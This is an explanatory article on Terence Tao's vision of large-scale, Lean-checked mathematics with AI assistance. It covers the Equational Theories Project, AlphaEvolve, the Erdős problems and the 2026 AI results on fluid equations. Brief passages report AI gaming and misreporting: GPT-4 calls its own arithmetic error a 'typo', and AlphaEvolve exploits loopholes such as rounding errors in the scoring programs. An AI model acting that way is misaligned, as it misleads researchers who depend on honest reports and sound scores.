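# Terence Tao's vision of "industrial-scale mathematics" with AI and Lean

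## What Tao proposed in the 2024 interview

Industrial-scale mathematics is Terence Tao's name for research organized like factory production, in which many people and machines each prove small pieces of a large project and a computer program checks every piece. Tao used the phrase in an October 2024 interview with Matteo Wong for The Atlantic, *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math*. He said that this kind of mathematics did not really exist yet.

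Tao, born in Adelaide in 1975, is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. He started calculus at seven and at ten became the youngest-ever medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to journalist Kevin Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, a June 2026 excerpt from a book about Lean. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, partly for a theorem he proved with Ben Green about evenly spaced sequences of prime numbers. He has also worked on the equations of fluid flow and on faster medical imaging, and since 2007 he has kept a blog where he does much of his research in public.

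### The tools

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The user writes the proof as code in a formal language, and the code compiles only if the argument is valid. Tao uses a proof assistant called Lean. In Asterisk's *automating math*, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean contrasts proof assistants with a calculator, which can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but cannot check the proof that the square root of two is irrational. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of results already checked, so a new project can start from undergraduate mathematics rather than from the axioms.

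Formalisation means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language. It is slow, mostly because human proofs leave out whatever a competent reader can supply. Tao (2024) gives some examples in *Machine assisted proof*, an article for the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. Faced with an expression like "a to the power b", a proof assistant may need to know whether a and b are natural, real or complex numbers, because zero to the power zero is interpreted slightly differently in these systems. Mathematicians treat (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) as the same object, but most formal systems don't, so somebody has to write the code that connects them. When Tao first tried Lean, in October 2023, he thought he might formalise a ten-page paper in a week. According to Hartnett, it took nearly a month, and the mathematically hard parts were the easier ones to enter. In 2024 Tao estimated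 that a correct formal proof took about 20 times as much effort as an informal one, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to getting that ratio below one.

A large language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write arguments and code. This process does not guarantee that the output is true. Tao's article retells a case in which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 gave 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 as 120, then produced a step-by-step justification that reached the correct answer, 92, and described the 120 as a typo. Proof assistants such as Lean are reliable but painful to use. Tao proposed combining them with language models, which are pleasant to use, so that each would make up for the other's weakness.

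### From fragile proofs to a supply chain

In the interview, which the UCLA Faculty Association reprinted as *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao begins by arguing that one wrong step can make a whole proof collapse. A hundred people could in principle each take one piece of a proof, but without coordination the pieces may not fit together. Tao said that projects with more than five people are very rare for this reason. His Notices article attributes the difficulty to the need for every co-author to trust and verify the work of every other. There are 10 pairs of co-authors in a group of five and 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

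A proof assistant removes that burden because the program accepts or rejects each contribution, so nobody has to vouch for a stranger's work. Tao told Wong that this amounts to a "100 percent guarantee", but he had been more careful in his Notices article for mathematicians. There he allows that the proof assistant might have a bug, or that a definition in the formal statement might differ subtly from the intended one, though he thought either was unlikely. Since collaborators don't have to trust each other, one person can specialise in proving a single type of result, as a supplier in a modern supply chain makes a single part.

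Tao went quickly over one difficulty. Somebody has to choose pieces that add up to the theorem, and state each piece before Lean can check it. For a proof that already exists, this takes careful editing. For a theorem that nobody has proved, finding the right pieces may be most of the work. Tao acknowledged this gap in the Notices article, where he described formalisation projects that already involved scores of people but called it only "conceivable" that the same division of labour would work for new results.

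The next obstacle is that formal languages are fussy. Tao said that translation is close to what language models are built for, and that the dream is to explain a proof to a chatbot in ordinary language while it writes the formal version. Wong asked whether the chatbot would then be only an interface, not a source of knowledge or ideas. Tao agreed that this was its role in this part of the plan, and called it "a really useful glue".

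Tao wanted to use AI on broad, shallow problems, rather than the kind of single hard problem that one or two mathematicians are usually pictured working on for seven years. He thought that giving AI the hardest problems was naive and would probably not go very well, and people were working on those anyway. His example was the Equational Theories Project, then a few days old, which aims to determine which of several thousand algebraic equations imply which others. Each question is relatively easy, but there are a great many of them. Earlier researchers had studied one or two equations exhaustively, like a craftsman making toys one at a time, whereas the project works like a factory that makes thousands. Genetics had already changed in this way. Sequencing one organism's genome used to fill a doctoral thesis, but machines now sequence whole populations, and geneticists ask questions they could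 not have asked before.

Wong brought up AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Tao replied that it had not made protein science obsolete, but people had to change the problems they studied. Mathematicians once computed tables of sines for navigators, and later solved differential equations by hand, and they found other things to do when machines took over. This history supports Tao to a point, but people could specify completely how to compute a sine table before any machine did it. The implications are less clear for a system that can come up with its own arguments.

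### How good the AI was, and how good Tao expected it to get

Wong had sought Tao out because of his posts about o1, the "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in September 2024. In the posts, which Willison (2024) quotes, Tao described giving o1 a complex analysis problem. It could reach a correct and well-written solution with "a lot of hints and prodding", but it did not find the key ideas by itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao said that working with it felt roughly like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and that earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one.

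After the line went viral, Tao changed "graduate student" to "static simulation of a graduate student" and apologised for suggesting that real students could be ranked on a single scale of competence. He told Wong that he had meant only the work of a research assistant, who carries out the tedious steps once somebody has an idea. He described giving the model a problem he already knew how to solve. It ignored his first hint and tried something that failed. When he pointed this out, it apologised, followed his instructions reasonably well, and got stuck again. It managed the routine parts but did not find the cleverest steps.

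Tao's deeper complaint was that the models, unlike students, do not learn. Each new session starts from nothing, and one user's corrections make up a tiny share of the next model's training data. This is a fair description of any single model, but Tao recognized that later models could improve. In the September posts he guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement, together with links to proof assistants and algebra software, might produce the equivalent of a competent student, and that this would be of significant use in research. He based his low opinion of o1 on a few problems tried by one user, and he did not present it as a limit on what later models could do.

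Tao compared the longer-term future of mathematics to chess, which still thrives even though engines beat every human player. A reasonably good player can now guess at a move and have an engine check it 20 moves ahead. Tao imagined a mathematician similarly asking "What if I try this approach?" and guiding a chatbot through the hours of work. But the comparison could also suggest that mathematicians won't be needed, since a chess engine can win without a human partner and people keep playing because they care about the human game. Tao argued more directly that at the frontier "we will always need humans and AI" because they have different strengths. He said AI is good at turning billions of pieces of data into one answer, while people are good at making inspired guesses from ten observations.

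### What Tao had said before

Two phrases often quoted alongside the Atlantic interview come from an earlier one, Christoph Drösser's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, which Scientific American published in June 2024. Drösser asked Tao about a prediction by Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, two founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, that within two to three years machines would be better than any human at finding proofs, and mathematics would be "solved" as chess is. Tao answered that in three years AI would be a great "co-pilot", able to fill in a step that a mathematician believes is true but cannot quite see why. He found the xAI timetable "a little bit aggressive", though he granted that another major breakthrough could change things.

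In the same answer, he spoke of proving "hundreds of theorems or thousands of theorems at a time", with human mathematicians directing the AIs, which gives AI a larger role than glue. Tao also imagined 20 people and a number of AIs proving a big theorem together, each doing little pieces, though he thought this was many years off. He expected there to be "project manager" mathematicians who would break up a problem and delegate the parts without understanding all of the mathematics. He said people would still be driving "at least for now", but things might be different in 50 years. These views don't fit very well with the "always" from October.

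Drösser, unlike Wong, objected that a proof is supposed to explain why something is true, and asked what happens to understanding when machines write the proofs. Tao answered that mathematics is already too large for any one person to grasp, that researchers routinely rely on theorems they could not trace back to the axioms, and that he was comfortable leaving the checking to computers. If an AI produced an ugly, incomprehensible proof, people could study it much as scientists study nature, for instance by deleting one of its ten hypotheses to see whether the argument still works. He foresaw an industry of people extracting insight from such proofs.

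The checking part of the plan is much older than ChatGPT. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project, in which dozens of people worked on a problem together in the comments of a blog. Tao took part and led some of the later projects. He liked the energy, but a moderator had to check every contribution by hand, which limited how far the method could grow.

On 10 November 2014, Tao sat on a panel at Stanford with four other winners of the new Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics. *2015 Math Panel with Donaldson, Kontsevich, Lurie, Tao, Taylor, Milner* (Breakthrough Prize, 2016) is the official record. Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of others, and that computers might check the results in place of human referees. According to Hartnett, the moderator and the other laureates found this more preposterous than the panel's earlier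 talk of living in a computer simulation.

Notes from the day in experimentalmath.info's *Big Bucks for Big Breakthroughs* give a milder impression. Tao pointed to biology papers with over 300 authors and physics papers with over 2,000, and Jacob Lurie, another laureate, answered that most mathematics papers still had one author or a few. But Lurie also wished for a proof checker with a better interface, one that would not take 100 times as long as writing the proof down. The notes are rough paraphrase and would not have recorded laughter or a raised eyebrow, so they do not contradict Hartnett. They suggest that at least one of Tao's colleagues wanted the same tool but was put off by how long it took to use.

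### The reception in autumn 2024

Most of the press focused on the chatbot and left out the proof assistant. TechCrunch's *The 'Mozart of Math' isn't worried about AI replacing math nerds* (2024), whose headline ended with the word "ever", opened with the idea that AI might never beat its human teachers. Tao had not said that; his remark about students who learn concerned the models of the day. The short item also left out Lean, the five-person limit and the problem of trust. The Decoder's *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"* kept more, including the passage on broad and shallow problems, but it mentioned proof assistants only as something for chatbots to translate into. It therefore left out why large teams would become possible.

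The Math Scholar blog post *Terence Tao's vision of AI assistants in research mathematics* made nearly the opposite selection. It quoted at length the passages on fragility, trust and the supply chain, and stopped before those on toy factories and genomes. It then added the "co-pilot" answer from June, correctly labelled, and concluded that the central idea of a proof "still must arise from a human mathematician". Tao had agreed when Drösser put a similar claim to him as a description of the present, but had immediately added that things might proceed differently in future.

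OpenAI's *Virtual Event* page advertised a discussion with Tao by quoting Wong's sentence about industrial-scale mathematics. At the event, on 3 December 2024, Tao compared mathematics to film-making, where nobody expects one person to produce, edit, act and raise the money. According to the transcript, OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), he also doubted that AI would take over completely "for many decades".

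The most developed objection came that same month from the number theorist Michael Harris, in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. Harris was answering the Notices article and a lecture Tao had given in London in July on the same ideas. He granted that Tao made a pretty good case, but objected that it left out politics. Tao wrote of what would become possible "as technology advances", whereas Harris stressed that technology companies and their investors decide what gets built. Harris also found it telling that Tao chose the term "project manager" over "orchestra conductor" or "team leader". He recalled Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculation of logarithms as a pyramid with a mass of workers at the bottom, and who marvelled that the least intelligent of them made the fewest errors. Harris thought this a likelier model for divided mathematical labour than the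 "citizen science" Tao hoped for. He also complained that the Notices article didn't mention the energy AI consumes.

Others thought Tao too cautious. Harris quotes Szegedy, who after a long talk with Tao judged him "out of touch" with what was coming up quickly. By then, Szegedy expected a superhuman AI mathematician in 2026. The mathematician John Baez doubted that broad and shallow work was worth doing. Hartnett reports that the Equational Theories Project seemed to Baez "a colossal waste of time", though he admitted to feeling the same way about college football. These critics objected to the plan's politics, its timetable and the value of its results, but none of them disputed that Lean could check the proofs.

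Tao's plan included three testable claims, and all three were tested over the next two years. The first is that machine checking lets a large group, including strangers, build a single piece of mathematics together. The second is that AI will remain an assistant that works best on broad collections of easier problems, while people supply the ideas for the deep ones. The third is that mathematicians can safely build on a checked proof before anyone understands it.

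## Whether Lean lets many contributors build one result

The Equational Theories Project tested Tao's claim that a large group of strangers can build one piece of mathematics if Lean checks their work. Tao announced the project on his blog on 25 September 2024. The idea came from a question on MathOverflow, an online forum for mathematicians, about how two algebraic laws relate. Tao wanted to answer the same question for thousands of laws.

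### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements of the set into an element of the set. The operation doesn't have to obey any other rules. The integers form a magma under addition and another under subtraction. An equational law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements. For example, the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, holds for addition but not for subtraction. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

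Take the law x ◇ y = x, under which the operation always returns the element on the left. It implies the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). On the left-hand side, x ◇ y is x, which leaves x ◇ z, and that is x again. The right-hand side has the form "x ◇ something", so it is also x. The law does not imply commutativity, and a single counterexample proves this. On a set with the two elements 0 and 1, the operation has the following table, where the row gives the left-hand element:

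| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Here 0 ◇ 1 is 0, but 1 ◇ 0 is 1.

The project considered every law that uses ◇ at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, ignoring the choice of letters and the order of the two sides, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. The goal was to settle each one in Lean. No general procedure can decide every question of this kind, so nobody knew in advance whether this would be possible. The project's own paper, *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), reports that a comparable earlier study covered 60 laws.

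### Settling 22 million implications

About 37.12% of the implications are true, but contributors had to prove only 10,657 of them directly. Most of the others follow by transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). Duality also helps, because a true implication stays true when one swaps the two sides of every ◇ in both laws. This works because exchanging the rows and columns of a magma's table gives the table of another magma.

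Transitivity saves so much work here because 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to x = y, so they force the magma to have only one element. Every law holds in a one-element magma, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. This gives about seven million implications, 86% of all the true ones, and contributors only had to connect each of these laws to x = y to get them.

To refute an implication, one needs a magma that satisfies the first law and violates the second. A single operation table can refute thousands of implications, because it refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it violates. Contributors searched all of the about 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements, and 524 of these tables refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. The roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements were too many to search. For the remaining implications, contributors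 tried magmas given by formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by, where a law becomes a condition on a and b. Some false implications have no finite counterexample. One way to refute these is to build an infinite table one entry at a time, following rules that ensure no new entry breaks the first law.

The easy cases went quickly. Hartnett reports that the group resolved more than 99% of the implications within days and had 238 left after a month. Progress then slowed, with about 30 left at the new year and four at the end of March, by which time many people had drifted away. The hardest refutation showed that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). It took several months to find and formalise, and needed just over 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors. On 14 April 2025 Tao told the group that it had completed its primary goal.

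A side project asked the same questions about finite magmas only, for which 820 more implications are true. The answers can differ because a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element cannot send two elements to the same place, whereas on an infinite set it can. In December 2025, Bolan and colleagues still could not tell whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, for finite magmas, though they guessed that it does not. This was the only finite case still open, apart from its mirror image under duality.

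The Equational Theories Project's *Equation 677*, a chapter of the project's online notes, explains why the case was so hard to settle. A finite counterexample has to satisfy law 677 and contain an element x for which y ◇ x = x has no solution y. The chapter proves that no linear formula can produce one, which ruled out one of the group's most productive methods. The Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a public record of the Lean community's discussions, shows that in February 2026 contributors were still building new magmas that satisfy 677. In December 2026 the mathematician David Roberts announced the answer in a blog post, theHigherGeometer's *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026). Some finite magmas satisfy 677 and violate 255, so the implication is false and the finite map is complete as well.

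### From Tao's list to an automatic queue

Tao had tried out the division of labour a year earlier, on a theorem that already had a proof. In November 2023 he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The conjecture says, very roughly, that a set of numbers must have a lot of structure if adding each pair of different numbers in it gives few distinct sums. Ten large numbers picked at random usually give 45 distinct sums, while the numbers 1 to 10 give only 17.

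Four days later Tao invited volunteers to formalise the proof. His co-authors had little interest in learning Lean. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, set up a blueprint, which is an outline in ordinary mathematical language that links each step to its Lean code. Tao cut the argument into lemmas, or intermediate results, of about five lines each, where those in a normal paper might run to 20. He posted lists of outstanding lemmas, volunteers replied to claim them, and he recorded the claims by hand. One volunteer finished a task 46 minutes after Tao posted it. The formalisation took about three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code.

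Johan Commelin, the director of Mathlib, doubted that other people could repeat this, since Tao's name had attracted so much of the help. He also pointed out that young mathematicians got no clear credit for such work when they applied for jobs. Tao offered to mention contributions in letters of reference, but that solves the problem only for people who work with him.

The equational project had over fifty contributors, and a list kept by hand would have taken up too much of the organisers' time. They borrowed a system from software engineering instead:

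1. An organiser posts a task on GitHub, a website for sharing code, often after a discussion in the group's chat.
2. A contributor claims the task by commenting on it, and a script ensures that only one person holds it at a time.
3. The contributor writes the Lean code and submits it.
4. Scripts compile the code and run further checks, and other people review it.
5. If all is well, a maintainer merges the code into the shared collection.

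Contributors could give a task back if they got stuck, and they could start their own investigations without asking anyone. Tao soon wrote that a lot was going on that he was "not fully aware of". This would have been a serious problem in the Polymath projects, where a moderator had to check everything. The group also extended beyond universities and companies. Seven of the final paper's 34 authors describe themselves as unaffiliated.

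The project still depended heavily on a few people. Maintainers had to review definitions, proofs and scripts, and keep the automation running. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists on a large experiment, who need a reasonable grasp of both the big picture and the details. This is more than Tao had expected his "project managers" to understand. The group started with too few maintainers, which led to problems such as contributors developing their own theory of free magmas before they noticed that Mathlib already had one.

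### What the guarantee covers

Tao's "100 percent guarantee" depends on the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean that checks whether a proof establishes a given statement. If the statement is wrong because somebody mistyped it or misunderstood a definition, Lean will still certify a proof of it. The kernel could also have a bug, though this is rare, and the project guarded against it by running its proofs through two additional checkers. It also banned a Lean command that relies on the compiler, which is larger and less trusted than the kernel.

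The contributors' own mistakes illustrate the danger of a wrong statement. While working on the last finite case, they gave an automated theorem prover called Prover9 some facts that hold in finite magmas and tried to derive law 255 from law 677. They misunderstood Prover9's conventions about how much of a formula "for all" applies to, so they entered different assumptions from the ones they intended. Prover9 then produced proofs of an implication that the 2026 counterexamples show to be false. Translating such a proof into Lean would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have required a proof of the bad assumption. But only a human reader can catch the same mistake in the statement of the theorem itself.

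The complete map also relies on software that Lean does not check. Contributors formalised the 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, and ordinary programs worked out the remaining 21.4 million from these. The logic is simple, so a serious error seems unlikely, but no single Lean theorem states the whole result. The same is true of *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (Le Floch, 2026), a follow-up by one of the contributors that studies laws for associative operations. Le Floch describes a subtle bug in an early Python script. The script wrote an equation with its sides in the wrong order, so the equation was no longer on the project's list, but the script still computed a list number for it.

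Lean's checking was still useful, because many of the informal proofs in the project contained errors. Marco Petracci, a contributor who wrote a master's thesis about the project, found mistakes in the informal version of one refutation while formalising it in Lean. With over fifty people submitting work, human referees would surely have missed some of these errors.

Tao's guarantee therefore holds for the step from a statement to its proof, which is the step that matters most when strangers submit work. The equational project was an easy case because its statements were one-line equations and its basic definition was very short, so almost anyone could check that they had the intended meaning. In fields where definitions run to many pages, experts have to check the statements, and collaborators have to trust those experts.

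### What did the proving

Language models mostly helped to write code for the project's websites and to complete lines of Lean, although some participants had hoped they would generate many of the proofs. ChatGPT made one notable mathematical contribution by guessing a set of rewriting rules for one law. After contributors verified them, the rules settled every implication from that law. Bolan and colleagues found that, on the difficult cases, language models suggested nothing useful that contributors hadn't already thought of.

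Contributors proved the true implications mostly with automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules. To show that A implies B, a prover such as Vampire assumes that A is true and B is false, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Provers can have bugs, so contributors wrote programs to rebuild the arguments as Lean proofs. Even Prover9, an old prover whose development has mostly stopped, can prove every true implication in the project with suitable settings, and it needs at most a second per law for nearly all of the laws. In hindsight, the true implications hardly needed many contributors, who mattered much more for the false ones, especially the last few hundred.

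In December 2025, participants in another Zulip thread discussed repeating the project with newer AI tools (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). One participant quoted the view that the older provers cost much less and could already settle nearly everything that the newer tools could. That view concerns cost on easy problems and tells us little about what language models can do on hard ones. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes how language-model agents were by 2026 writing the Lean proofs for a large catalogue in a neighbouring area, while people chose the targets.

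The project also trained a small neural network to predict, without proof, whether one law implies another. It was 99.7% accurate, which still leaves about 66,000 wrong answers among the 22 million, with no way to tell which ones they are.

Bolan and colleagues suspect that because they used automated provers so early, people didn't look for the more interesting proofs that some implications had. With law 854, by contrast, contributors developed a sophisticated theory to refute implications from it, and only later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. They would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

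The map itself was never likely to interest many mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, found the social experiment fascinating but the mathematics boring. The best answer to John Baez's "colossal waste of time" is what contributors discovered along the way. They found "magma cohomology", a technique for building larger magmas out of smaller ones that generalises an established theory about groups. Baez is an expert on that theory, but when Tao asked him about the new version, he admitted he had never seen it. Contributors also noticed that the finite magmas satisfying one law always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, for some whole number n, but nobody has proved this.

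### How much of mathematics fits the method

Bolan and colleagues give several reasons why the project worked. It was highly modular, so people could work on a few implications without understanding anyone else's contribution. It required little background in algebra or in Lean. It had a precise goal, and everyone could see how many implications were left. The problems ranged from trivial to very hard, so an idea that failed on one implication could still settle a hundred others. Contributors could also use existing provers almost unchanged.

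Other classification problems share these features. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, another large group of contributors worked out the most steps a five-state Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can take before it stops. They analysed about 180 million machines, found that the answer is 47,176,870, and checked the final proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Tao did not lead that project, which partly answers Commelin's worry.

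The equational project's direct follow-ups have stuck to closely related problems. Le Floch's paper covers associative operations, and *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) covers operations whose tables contain every element exactly once in each row and column. A contest that Tao organised with Damek Davis and the SAIR Foundation reuses the original problem. According to *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026), a correct answer earns credit only with a Lean proof or a checked counterexample.

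Formalising a known proof can also meet most of the conditions, but only once the background it relies on has been formalised. Volunteers on the Freiman–Ruzsa project spent much of the first week adding basic probability theory that Mathlib lacked. The Fermat's Last Theorem project, which needs far more background, later adopted the equational project's task system.

Research on a single deep theorem is harder to divide among contributors. Bolan and colleagues acknowledge that traditional projects usually involve a few extremely hard problems, where partial progress is difficult to turn into clean partial results. The organisers of the equational project didn't have to break up their question, because it already consisted of 22 million small ones that anyone could state on the first day. The project did reach a hard problem in the refutation that took 4,000 lines. Lean let contributors trust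 each other's steps there, but they still had to find the argument, and they worked much as mathematicians always have, revising the outline and the proof together over several months.

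## Whether AI stays an assistant on broad problems

Language models did little of the proving in the Equational Theories Project, so the project provides little evidence of how far AI can go. In 2024 Tao expected AI to be most useful where there are many fairly easy problems, and expected people to keep supplying the ideas. In the interview that the UCLA Faculty Association reprinted, he added that it seemed inefficient to duplicate what humans are already good at. Two months later, at the OpenAI event, he said the new tools might scan hundreds or thousands of problems at once.

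Simple arithmetic supports this position. Suppose an AI system can solve 2% of the open problems in some collection. A mathematician who tries it on one problem will almost certainly get nothing, but one who tries it on 600 should get about 12 solutions. If Lean can reject the wrong answers, the other 588 attempts use only computing time. No human team could spend months on each of 600 problems. The argument works even if the AI is much worse than a good mathematician, but it is not a reason to keep AI off hard problems once its success rate on those rises.

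Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, thinks AI will go well beyond this role. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) describes his medal lecture, in which he suggested that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics and will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Tao's division of labour leaves conjectures and definitions to people. Tsimerman had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

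Amit Sahai, a computer scientist and colleague of Tao's at UCLA, thinks some of this has already happened. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sahai (2026) wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas". He distinguished this from quickly carrying out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

### Many problems at once

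Tao helped run one of the largest tests of breadth. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most ask for an object that is extreme in some way, such as the largest sofa that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A person writes a program that scores any proposed object. A language model then writes programs that generate objects, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly keeps the programs whose objects score best and has the model modify them.

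AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of the problems and beat it on several. Sometimes it turned answers for a few particular cases into a general formula. For one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, two other DeepMind systems then proved the formula and checked the proof in Lean. People still had to choose the problems and write the scoring programs. The programs needed care because AlphaEvolve would exploit any loophole, such as a rounding error. It also did better when an expert wrote the prompt. This fits the 2024 position closely.

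Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left a larger collection of more than 1,100 problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Real solutions followed, and by March 2026 people had solved about 50 of the problems with AI assistance. Around 600 were still open.

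Tao gave these figures in *Terence Tao*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Almost all of the 50 problems had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and the solution typically combined an obscure technique with a known result. For about a month, AI systems solved some problems entirely by themselves. These solutions then stopped coming, even though three separate groups had tried leading models on every problem in the list. In systematic studies, the success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1% or 2%. Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human, in a mountain range with walls of every height. They clear the low walls but can't grab a handhold halfway up a high one and start again from there.

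In another Atlantic interview, in February 2026, Tao called the Erdős solutions "cheap wins". He compared traditional research to case studies, and the research AI allows to population surveys. A case study looks at one problem in depth, while a survey can show which methods tend to work across a thousand. He also objected to push-button autonomy, where the user hands over a problem and waits for an answer. He told Patel the next month that mathematicians use problems to build their intuition, and that getting answers immediately may inhibit this.

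In 2023, Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author if used correctly. When Patel reminded him of this, he said he was "pretty pleased" with how the prediction had turned out. He estimated that his current papers would take five times as long to write without AI, because they contain more code, pictures and literature searches. But he still did the hardest part with pen and paper, and he expected combinations of humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer".

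Patel objected that AI models can attempt every problem within their ability at once, because a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. A modest improvement in the models would therefore lead to many solutions at the same time. Tao agreed, and thought that the next big advance might solve a few more problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had worked on this problem, so it was not an easy one.

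### Ten problems with unpublished answers

Success stories like these leave out the failures. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, was designed to count both successes and failures. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses ten problems from current research whose solutions were at most eight pages long and had never appeared online. The problems varied a lot in difficulty. One had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, while the contributors of another found the decisive counterexample within an afternoon. The organisers checked in advance that several leading models could not solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

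They then ran four AI systems themselves. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a language model many times and organise its work. One came from Princeton, one from UCLA, and one from a team mostly from ETH Zurich. Tao and Sahai were principal investigators on the UCLA entry. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

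Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. ChatGPT cost $117 for all ten, about $12 a problem, and the UCLA harness, which used the same model, cost $4,799. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* concluded that the systems were useful but deeply flawed assistants.

The AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's earlier paper, and some copied his terminology without citing him. Many solutions explained routine steps at length but gave too little detail on the difficult ones. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Yet on three problems, AI systems found arguments that differed from the human solutions, and one of these arguments, about random differential equations, impressed the referees. So by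 June 2026, models that anyone could pay to use were already supplying some ideas of their own. But people had posed every question, and Abouzaid and colleagues had no proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions, so their results don't bear on that part of Tsimerman's forecast.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 3 September 2026, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a primarily AI-generated solution was "increasingly realistic", and one came five days later.

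Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just announced a related result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the method adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to an existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the method then adds a finer ripple and repeats the process. It also needs an external force on the fluid, which had not been smooth in earlier work. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth, with significant AI input, and formalised the argument in Lean.

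The next day OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a blowup for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with forcing, as Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. The official statement of the prize problem allows a smooth external force, so a forced blowup is enough to answer it, but most mathematicians would still rather know what a fluid does without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, again with heavy use of AI, that blowup can occur without forcing. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they followed one of the expected routes, computing an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it.

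People therefore supplied the general strategies for both of Alpöge and Buckmaster's results. The human contribution to OpenAI's result is harder to establish. Buckmaster accused the company of misconduct, and the announcement set off a debate about credit and how much people and machines had each contributed, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math*. They quote Buckmaster as calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. Tao had compared the future of mathematics to chess in 2024 because human players still thrive with the help of engines, whereas Buckmaster was referring to a human's defeat.

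### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results at once. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results, while *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known and important open problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who gives 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Some of the difference may arise because one source counted papers and another counted distinct results.

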